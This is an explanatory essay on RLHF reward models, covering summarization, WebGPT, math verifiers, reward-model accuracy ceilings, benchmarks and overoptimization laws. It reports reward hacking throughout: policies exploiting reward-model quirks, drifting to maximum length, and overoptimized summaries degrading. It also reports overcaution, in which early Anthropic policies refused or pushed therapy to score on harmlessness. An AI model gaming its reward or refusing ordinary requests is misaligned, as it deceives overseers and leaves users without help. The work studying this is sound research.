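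The researchers closely followed Stiennon and colleagues' training recipe, using versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters. For the final test, they used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which the models had never seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and scored the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. These readers resemble the experts in Cotra's sandwiching proposal because they knew the whole book, unlike the raters who supplied the training data.

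Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but averaged significantly higher than the model's. Among the 175-billion-parameter models, those trained with reinforcement learning clearly beat those trained only by imitation. Judgments from people who had not read the books therefore seem to have improved the summaries, as rated by people who had, though the reinforcement learning models had also learned from much more data.

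The higher levels of the procedure probably contributed little to this. Training on only the opening of each book (some 10 to 13 passages and the summary that joins them) worked about as well as training on every level. The last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Mistakes did accumulate from level to level, which Leike and colleagues had left open, and summaries of whole books scored much lower than summaries at any single step.

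Some of the problems came from dividing the task. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. Because the model was not given the rest of the chapter, it summarized this as a marriage proposal. Small signs of love or resentment may also be too minor for any chapter summary, even when they add up to a major theme. The finished summaries often read like lists of events.

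Wu and colleagues also ran the experiment that Stiennon's group could not afford, in which the same trained raters wrote demonstrations and compared outputs. They used a 6-billion-parameter model and short passages, which people can judge directly. Comparing two summaries took about a third as long as writing one, so 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons took as much time as about 6,700 demonstrations. The resulting model matched one trained to imitate 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, which took as much time as about 13,300 demonstrations, the model significantly outperformed one trained to imitate 20,000.

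This is good evidence that comparisons add something that more imitation does not, at least once a model summarizes fairly well. Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, still thought in 2023 that imitation was nearly as good for commercial purposes. Both can be true, since customers may not care much about an advantage that raters reliably notice.

### Answering questions with a web browser

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages. It then wrote a paragraph-length answer with the quotations as references. Most of the questions came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The references made the raters' job easier, because checking whether a source supports a claim takes less expertise than finding out whether the claim is true.

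People first used the browser to answer questions, which produced about 6,000 demonstrations. Raters then made about 21,500 comparisons between model-written answers. The best system was trained to imitate the demonstrations. It wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the references and hired new raters who had not seen the detailed instructions. The researchers considered the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful, partly because many Reddit questions had only a few low-effort answers.

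Raters also preferred the best-of-64 answers to those from imitation alone 68% of the time, and preferred answers from reinforcement learning to those from imitation alone 58% of the time. If all these results lie on one Bradley–Terry scale, imitation alone would have beaten the demonstrators about 37% of the time and reinforcement learning about 45%. On that estimate, the system outperformed the demonstrators only when the best of many attempts was picked. The reward model scores the best of 64 above a fresh answer about 98% of the time, well above the 68% rate at which raters preferred it.

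Best-of-64 had an advantage that had little to do with the reward, because every attempt was a new browsing session. The system could visit many more websites and choose between the results with hindsight. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 hardly helped. Nakano and colleagues suggested that both methods were optimizing the same imperfect reward model, and that reinforcement learning had made the attempts less varied.

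They also found that carefully tuning the imitation model closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the model trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers who tune their baseline carelessly could easily credit human feedback with an improvement that better supervised training would also have brought.

The system did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. 75% of its answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. These results were better than GPT-3's but worse than people's. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". The researchers thought their procedure encouraged models to choose references that would convince raters, even if those references did not fairly represent the evidence.

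### Verifiers for mathematics

In mathematics, researchers could check final answers instead of asking raters for preferences. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems. A fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each solution correct or incorrect only by its final answer. A second model, the verifier, was trained to predict those labels. On new problems, it chose the solution it scored highest out of 100. With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, so the verifier improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.

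A small verifier worked surprisingly well with a large solver, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that it often relied on rough cues instead of checking the work thoroughly. Results began to fall when the verifier had more than about 400 solutions to choose from. The researchers attributed this to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly, even though all its training labels came from an objective check.

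The labels had a weakness too, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often this happened in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used a 70-billion-parameter model and trained two kinds of reward model. The outcome reward model learned from final answers, like Cobbe's verifier. The step reward model learned from 9,856 labelled steps, which came from people marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

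The table shows results for models first trained to imitate human solutions. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the final answer came from either a majority vote or a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then RL on final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
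| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then RL on final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then RL on outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL on step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

As with WebGPT, most of the improvement came from selecting among sampled answers. Choosing the answer with the outcome reward model instead of by majority vote lowered the rate of wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points, and reinforcement learning against the same reward model lowered it by another 2.1. The expensive step labels made little difference.

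When the model had never been trained to imitate human solutions, rewarding final answers directly led to flawed reasoning more often than training against an outcome reward model. Flawed reasoning appeared in 12.4% of right answers with the first method and 5.5% with the second, with the reward model choosing the answers in both cases. The share of wrong answers was also lower with the second method, at 13.8% compared with 16.6%. The reward model was trained only on final answers, yet its scores agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and warned that it might be specific to GSM8K. The measurements of flawed reasoning are noisy. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to report a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

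A 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues used 800,000 human step labels, about 80 times as many as DeepMind had. Its model solved 78% of a representative subset of MATH, a much harder collection of problems. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites this study and Uesato's work as evidence that step labels make reward models more reliable.

A step reward model is still a learned predictor, and a policy can learn to exploit it. *VeriGate* (2026) describes policies that raise their step scores through quirks of the reward model without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* makes the same objection and proposes replacing learned judgments of steps with checks that a program can run.

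### New skills or existing ones

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it. The report concludes that the model's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining. RLHF did not lower this average, though Ouyang and colleagues had found in 2022 that it made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some public benchmarks.

The comparison covers only multiple-choice questions. These depend heavily on knowledge, and a model can learn little of that from a few tens of thousands of preference judgments. Feedback has more room to help with an essay or a long calculation, because the model has to organize what it knows. The GPT-4 report also attributes gains in factuality to post-training, so the flat exam average doesn't mean that post-training changed only the model's tone.

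In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RLHF, and it held up well against commercial assistants in human comparisons. They concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. This conclusion fits Cotra's idea of drawing out what a model already knows. But raters who compare single answers to everyday requests may not notice a weakness in long or difficult work.

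Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that RLHF models handled inputs unlike the training data better than supervised models did, so RLHF had taught something more general than the style of particular examples. The RLHF models' outputs were also much less varied, as one would expect if RLHF had concentrated probability on a few kinds of answer.

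WebGPT had to learn a new skill, because a model pretrained on ordinary text doesn't know the commands for a custom browser. The model learned them by imitating human demonstrators. Human preferences then helped it choose between attempts it could already make.

### Karpathy's "vibe check"

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI earlier that year, argued that RLHF is barely reinforcement learning. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, he called the reward model "just a vibe check" that gives high scores to whatever raters generally seem to like, as a proxy for the real objective of solving the problem. He added that RLHF cannot run for long before the language model learns to game the reward, and that nobody had convincingly demonstrated real reinforcement learning for language models in an open domain at scale.

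He illustrated the point with Go. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities*, he imagined training AlphaGo by asking people which of two board positions they preferred. About 100,000 such comparisons would train a reward model. The program would then learn to reach positions that looked good to people, whereas the real AlphaGo learned from winning games.

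A good reply is that many tasks, including Karpathy's own examples of summarizing an article and telling a joke, have no equivalent of winning. A joke succeeds if careful listeners find it funny, and a summary is good largely because informed readers find it accurate and useful. For such tasks the quality of the judgment matters most, and developers can improve it. Raters in 2020 judged summaries much more carefully than raters in 2019 did, and the people who scored the book summaries had read the books.

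The description "vibe check" also fits some reward models better than others. Uesato's outcome reward model was trained on whether answers were correct, and training against it produced sounder reasoning than rewarding correct answers directly. If a reward model learns only what raters like, that is because of its labels, and training it on different labels can change what it learns.

The reply doesn't address Karpathy's complaint about gaming. Cobbe's verifier was trained on objective labels, but its choices still got worse when it had too many solutions to choose from. Any learned scorer can make mistakes that a policy may find, whether its labels are based on human preferences or correct answers. The Decoder also quotes Karpathy as saying that objective rewards for open-ended tasks are possible in principle but will take creative thinking. Rubric rewards are one attempt to provide them.

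### Rewards for correct answers

A month after Karpathy's post, OpenAI released o1, the first publicly available reasoning model. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and published more about its methods than OpenAI had. Both companies trained their models with verifiable rewards, and Nathan Lambert reports large gains in mathematics and coding in the RLHF Book's *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*.

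DeepSeek reported that it did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken more compute and complicated the process. It still used reward models trained on human preferences for general requests that no rule could score.

A reward model can help over a short training run and still fail over a long one, so DeepSeek's result need not conflict with Uesato's finding that a learned reward model did better than direct rewards. Uesato and colleagues trained for at most five rounds, which gave the policy little opportunity to find the reward model's mistakes, whereas DeepSeek trained for much longer. Uesato's team also cared about sound reasoning, not only correct answers.

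Verifiable rewards raise the same question about new skills. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. Models trained on verifiable rewards solved more problems than their starting models when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. The researchers checked some of the reasoning by hand to make sure lucky guesses did not explain this result.

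A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate on that problem to 50% but stops it from ever solving another problem that it used to solve occasionally, its single-attempt score rises even though it can solve fewer problems.

Earlier experiments had shown the same trade-off. In WebGPT, reinforcement learning helped when the model gave one answer but added little once it could choose from many. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar pattern with imitation. As they fine-tuned a model for longer, its first guess kept improving, but the share of problems it could solve in 100 guesses fell sharply. Training can therefore reduce variety even without human feedback or reinforcement learning.

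Training with verifiable rewards also favours abilities the model already has. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward is zero and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. According to the RLHF Book, many teams therefore restrict training to problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

Even so, strengthening existing abilities can produce something that looks new. Suppose a solution needs 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in 38,000 attempts, too rarely to count as an ability. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model will succeed 37% of the time. Training on easier problems could make each step more reliable, and the model would then solve the harder problem often enough to be rewarded for it. Yue's results show that the training methods available in early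 2025 did not generally widen the range of problems models could solve, but they don't rule out that longer training on a broader set of problems could do so.

### The reward, the model and the computing

DeepSeek-R1 also started from a much stronger pretrained model than InstructGPT, trained with reinforcement learning for longer, and wrote out long reasoning before answering, so the change of reward does not explain the whole difference between them. The RLHF Book notes that many teams also removed the KL penalty, because runs had become longer and the reward was harder to over-optimize.

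The idea of rewarding correct answers was several years old by then. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues used it on a 6-billion-parameter model, which still got 89.3% of GSM8K problems wrong. Uesato and colleagues applied much the same method to a 70-billion-parameter model, which got 23.5% wrong. Part of the difference comes from their taking a majority vote over 96 solutions, but most of it probably comes from the stronger model. Lambert says several sources suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning became practical only with leading models from about 2024 onwards.

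Pretraining also overtook some of the gains from reward models. In November 2022, Uesato's best system, which combined imitation, reinforcement learning and selection from 96 solutions, reduced the error rate on GSM8K to 12.7%. In March 2023, OpenAI reported an error rate of 8.0% for GPT-4 before RLHF, although it had included part of the GSM8K training set in pretraining.

Isolating the effect of the reward requires holding the model and the number of attempts fixed. Uesato's 70-billion-parameter model, prompted with five worked examples, got 41.5% of the problems wrong by majority vote. After reinforcement learning on final answers, the same model got 23.5% wrong with the same number of attempts. This is a large improvement for a reward that needed no human judgment of the reasoning, and it nearly matched the 22.3% error rate from imitating human solutions.

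A matching experiment for preferences would train a second copy of the model on raters' comparisons of whole solutions, using the same problems and the same amount of compute. Uesato and colleagues came close, but their raters checked steps against a reference solution and marked mistakes, rather than choosing the solution they preferred.

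## How accurate could a reward model become?

A reward model's accuracy is the share of human comparisons outside its training data in which it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Guessing would score 50%. Reward models from 2020 to 2022 mostly scored between 62% and 75%. Disagreement between raters limited how high these scores could go, because raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons and no single prediction can match two people who choose differently.

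### The record from 2020 to 2022

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, gaining five more points would require either a model about seven times as large or about 1.5 million comparisons instead of 65,000.

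For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy in the training groups and 69.6% in the held-out group. Most of what the models had learned was therefore common to the raters.

Those reward models had only 6 billion parameters. OpenAI used that size even to train its 175-billion-parameter policy, because it took less computing power and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. If accuracy rose with model size as quickly on InstructGPT's much broader tasks as it did on summarization, the larger reward model would have been almost 9 points more accurate. There was also less independent data than the number of comparisons suggests. A rater who ranks nine answers produces 36 comparisons, but these overlap so heavily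 that a reward model trained on them as separate examples overfitted in a single pass over the data.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report Anthropic's figures in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected three successive batches of comparisons from crowdworkers, people hired online to chat with a model and choose the better of two answers. Accuracy was 74% on answers from an early model, 70% on answers picked by best-of-n, and 67% on answers from models already trained with RLHF.

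Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so the reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices better than the researchers did. This can happen because a reward model also learns habits that the raters share and the researchers don't, such as the 2019 raters' preference for copied sentences. High accuracy therefore doesn't mean the raters were right.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

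How often raters agree limits how accurate any reward model can be. Suppose that in one comparison, a share p of all raters would choose the more popular answer. The best prediction is the popular answer, which matches a randomly chosen rater with probability p. Two randomly chosen raters agree if both pick the popular answer or both pick the other one, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)².

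Both quantities are easier to compare in terms of the margin, d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity:

best accuracy = (1 + d)/2

agreement = (1 + d²)/2

Now average over all comparisons, and call the average agreement A. The average of d² must be 2A − 1. Because d is never more than 1, d² is never more than d, so the average of d is at least 2A − 1. And because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, the average of d is at most √(2A − 1). Putting these limits into the formula for best accuracy gives

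A ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the ceiling was somewhere between 72.6% and 83.6%. (This assumes that the test labels come from the same pool of raters, judging independently, and that the reward model isn't told who is judging. A model that knew each rater's tastes could do better.)

The ceiling on accuracy is lowest when every comparison either is unanimous or splits the raters evenly. For InstructGPT, 45% of comparisons would be unanimous and 55% would be evenly split. A perfect reward model would get all of the unanimous comparisons right and half of the others, for an accuracy of 72.6%. The actual accuracy of 72.4% would then be almost at the ceiling.

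The ceiling is highest when every comparison splits the raters in the same proportion, about 84 to 16. This could happen if the raters all had the same standard and made a mistake about one time in six. A perfect reward model would always side with the majority and miss only when the test label was a mistake. In that case, an accuracy of 72.4% is 11 points below the ceiling, and a better model or more data could close the gap.

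Real data contains both easy and hard comparisons. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer names Jacob Zuma, who had left office, and the preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a current source. Few raters would get that wrong. Stiennon and colleagues show a much harder comparison, between two summaries of a post by a bride who dreads shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary wrongly says she is unsure whether to try on dresses at all, and the other is accurate but misses the point of the post. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. If all raters split that way, the best possible prediction of a rater's choice would be right 57% of the time.

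### Which end is more likely

One can test this by checking whether the majority of three raters predicts another person's choice better than one rater does. If every comparison is either unanimous or a toss-up, the majority predicts no better, because voting changes nothing when raters agree and its result on a toss-up is still random. If disagreements are mostly slips, the majority predicts better, because voting removes many of them.

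In Stiennon's training data, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. On the part of the data with enough shared comparisons, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If the researchers judged much as the raters did, then under the formulas the majority's agreement with them would stay at 72% with the lowest possible ceiling and rise to 78% with the highest. The measured 77% is much closer to 78%, so the ceiling for that data was probably not far below its maximum of 83%.

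The researchers also measured agreement on pairs of summaries from the same model. The last column applies the formula above.

| Source of both summaries | Two raters | Reward model and a rater | Several raters' vote and another rater | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, 1.3 billion parameters | 68.6% | 70.8% | 74.4% | 68.6–80.5% |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion | 70.8% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 70.8–82.2% |
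| RLHF model, 6.7 billion | 60.4% | 62.3% | 66.0% | 60.4–72.8% |

The vote did better than a single rater in every row, though in the last two the difference is within the margin of error. A vote that leaves out the rater being predicted is a predictor, so the ceiling must be at least as high as the vote's score. The reward model was about as good as one trained person and probably worse than a small group.

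More careful judging can raise the limit on a reward model's accuracy. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of the increase may be politeness, but it suggests that many disagreements arose because one person had missed something.

The ceiling for InstructGPT is harder to estimate. If its raters disagreed for the same reasons, its reward model had real room to improve. But judging a story or a list of ideas depends more on taste than judging a summary does, and more careful judging doesn't remove differences of taste. I lean towards a ceiling some way above 72.6%, but I'm not confident how far above.

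### Why accuracy falls on close pairs

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the ceiling on accuracy for a comparison falls as the two answers get closer in quality. It is 88% when their scores differ by 2 points, 62% when they differ by half a point and 52% when they differ by a tenth of a point.

Training makes these gaps smaller. An untrained policy writes good and bad answers, and a reward model can easily tell them apart. RLHF makes the bad ones rare, and the remaining answers are similar and all fairly good. In the table above, the reward model's accuracy drops from about 70% on summaries from supervised models to 62% on summaries from the RLHF model, and agreement between raters drops too. The fall from 74% to 67% at Anthropic follows the same pattern.

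Late in a reinforcement learning run, the reward model has to rank one good answer against another. It has to do the same in best-of-n sampling, when it picks a winner from the top few of a hundred attempts. High accuracy on a mixture of good and bad answers gives little assurance that it can make these comparisons well.

Even frequent mistakes on close pairs do relatively little harm, because choosing the slightly worse of two good summaries matters little, and random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of updates. Mistakes that consistently favor the same kind of summary add up, and average accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model makes them.

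Stiennon and colleagues looked for such mistakes by asking people to make small improvements to summaries. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version 83% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did (84%). When the improvement made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model only 63%. A bias towards length can decide comparisons that are otherwise close, and the policies trained on these rewards drifted to the maximum length.

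Other tests gave very uneven results. The same reward model scored the original summary above a version with the people's roles swapped 97% of the time, though ROUGE can miss that kind of error completely. But it scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time. The smaller reward model, though less accurate overall, did so 85% of the time, so a more accurate reward model can still be worse at something that a policy might learn to exploit.

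### Benchmarks with right answers

For several years each lab measured accuracy on its own raters' comparisons, so nobody could compare the figures directly. *RewardBench* (2024), by Lambert and colleagues, was the first widely used public test. It consists of prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original RewardBench. The newer benchmark has four answers to each of 1,865 prompts, usually with only one correct, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots, which lowers the risk that a reward model has already trained on them.

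The labels mostly don't depend on raters' preferences. For instructions such as answering without the letter "u", a program checks the answers. For mathematics, the researchers verified every example by hand. For factual questions, two language models must independently agree on whether an answer is accurate. If the labels are correct, a reward model could reach 100%, so these scores can't be compared with the accuracy ceiling for predicting human preferences.

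The highest average in the paper's table is 84.1%, from a reward model with 8 billion parameters that outscored several with 70 billion. It got 98% on spotting off-topic answers and 97% on safety, but 78% on mathematics and 66% on precise instructions. The introduction still puts leading models below 40% on precise instructions, presumably because it was written before the newest models were added to the table. The table also includes general-purpose language models that judge answers in writing, and they do well in different categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% on mathematics, well above the overall leader, but only 81% on off-topic answers.

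Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models to see what affects accuracy. Larger models did better, and so did models trained on two collections of preference data combined rather than on either alone. In mathematics, the choice of starting model mattered most. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is strong at mathematics, beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Recognizing a correct solution takes some mathematical ability, and a reward model gains little of it from comparisons alone.

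The Ties category contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure the size of these gaps, which matters a great deal in training.

### Accuracy and what the policy gains

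A reward model is useful only if it improves the answers people get. Frick and colleagues, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF, possibly because developers had tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found a possible sign of this tuning. Scores on the old and new benchmarks correlated less closely for other groups' reward models than for their own.

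Malik and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicts how well a reward model performs in both of its main uses. For best-of-n, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one answer per question. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87.

With PPO the relationship was much weaker. The researchers trained the same starting model with 17 different reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests, and a version trained directly on the preference data, with no separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Very inaccurate reward models gave worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all raised the model's average to about 60.

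Some of the most accurate reward models hardly helped the policy. This happened when the reward model and the policy came from different lines of development, even if both started from the same pretrained Llama model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

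### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for this. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart it scores them.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good answer and a bad one. If the reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, it has ranked them correctly, but the policy gets almost no push towards the good one. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1 the push is 40 times as strong. Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the current policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

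(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the variance, so the researchers put every reward model on the same scale before comparing them. On that scale, a reward model has low variance when it uses most of its range to separate answers the policy rarely writes. So a reward model can suit one policy and not another, which may partly explain why Malik's mismatched pairs did badly.

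To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several rewards. They used another model's scores as the gold reward, in place of human judgment. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order.

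| Reward | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Gold reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed reward, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow.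 A simple average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

In the middle columns, the reward model that did best on the dataset did worst of the trained ones on the policy's own answers, which are the only ones it scores during training. The best of them reached only 66% accuracy on those answers. Rater disagreement cannot explain the shortfall, because the gold reward is perfectly consistent and 100% was possible. These were small models, but the result shows that ranking a policy's own answers can be hard even with consistent labels.

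Best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, so reward variance doesn't affect it and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This fits Malik's finding that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n performance much better than it predicts PPO performance.

Accuracy still determines which way the policy moves. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise to match. Accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting model. A less accurate reward model could produce a higher gold reward early on, but in longer runs the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes began to fall.

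## What happened when reward models were optimized harder?

If a policy trains against a fixed reward model for long enough, its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. This is called overoptimization, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Leike and colleagues described it in Atari games by 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic then found it in language models, and in 2022 OpenAI researchers fitted equations to the effect.

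### Summaries that got worse

Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimized an earlier version of their reward model, trained on about three-quarters of the final data. They trained a series of policies against it with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and raters compared each policy's summaries with those written by the Reddit users. Light optimization improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened further, raters' approval fell behind the reward model's predictions and then dropped. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with raters' preferences.

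The researchers published samples from a policy that had moved 250 nats from its starting point. Its summaries were long, poor and full of quirks, though they still gave the rough gist of each post. The policies behind the paper's main results had moved only 14 and 18 nats, so the success in summarization depended partly on stopping much earlier.

It may also have depended on newer data. Before training the final reward model, the researchers added about 17,500 comparisons, most of which included summaries from policies optimized against the earlier version, so the final model had trained on the kind of summary that optimization produces.

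### Two reward models that came apart

Collecting human judgments at every stage of a training run is slow and expensive. Bai and colleagues used a cheaper check, like an ordinary test for overfitting. They split Anthropic's comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One supplied the reward during training, while the other only scored the results. Their scores stayed close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other one, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit mistakes specific to that model.

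This test can miss part of the problem because the two reward models probably shared some mistakes. They had the same design and learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, and a policy that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores. Bai and colleagues called the experiments inconclusive for this reason. They also compared reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger ones were more robust to optimization.

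Crowdworkers provided a more direct check by comparing snapshots of a policy from different points in its training. Their ratings showed that the policy improved significantly, but by less than the reward model predicted. On ordinary answers, the reward model's scores had closely matched how often crowdworkers preferred one answer to another. Bai and colleagues attributed a significant part of the shortfall to the policy's answers becoming unlike those in the reward model's training data.

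A policy can also overoptimize one part of a reward while neglecting another. Anthropic trained its assistant to be helpful and harmless, and refusing to answer is an easy way to score well on harmlessness. Some early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training comparisons, while their helpfulness scores could still have been higher.

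### A reward model in place of the raters

These experiments showed that quality eventually declines, but gave no general way to predict when. Measuring this requires many human judgments, because the effects are small and each point on the curve needs its own set. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting so many by using a model in place of the human raters.

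"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, with the answer it scored higher always marked as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored its answers with the gold reward model during optimization. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1.

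This set-up measures how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want, because the gold model is right by definition. In one of the paper's examples, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold model gave 0.48 to "A sponge" and 0.55 to an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles. InstructGPT's reward models matched real raters' choices only about 72% of the time.

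The experiment is artificial in other ways. The gold model's labels are consistent, while human raters often disagree. The proxies also have the same architecture as the gold model, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Real overoptimization could therefore be worse than these results suggest.

### The laws for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues measured a policy's distance from the starting model as d, the square root of its KL divergence from that model. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. Bai and colleagues had already found that the score from the reward model rose roughly in proportion to d for much of training.

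The gold reward rises at first and then turns down. Writing R for the gain over the starting policy, the curve for best-of-n is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and the curve for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the benefit of optimization and β how quickly that benefit erodes. Their values depend on the method and the proxy.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula has an unrealistic infinite slope at d = 0, but the alternatives they tried gave worse fits or predictions.

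To find the peak for reinforcement learning, take the derivative of R:

dR/dd = α − β log d − β

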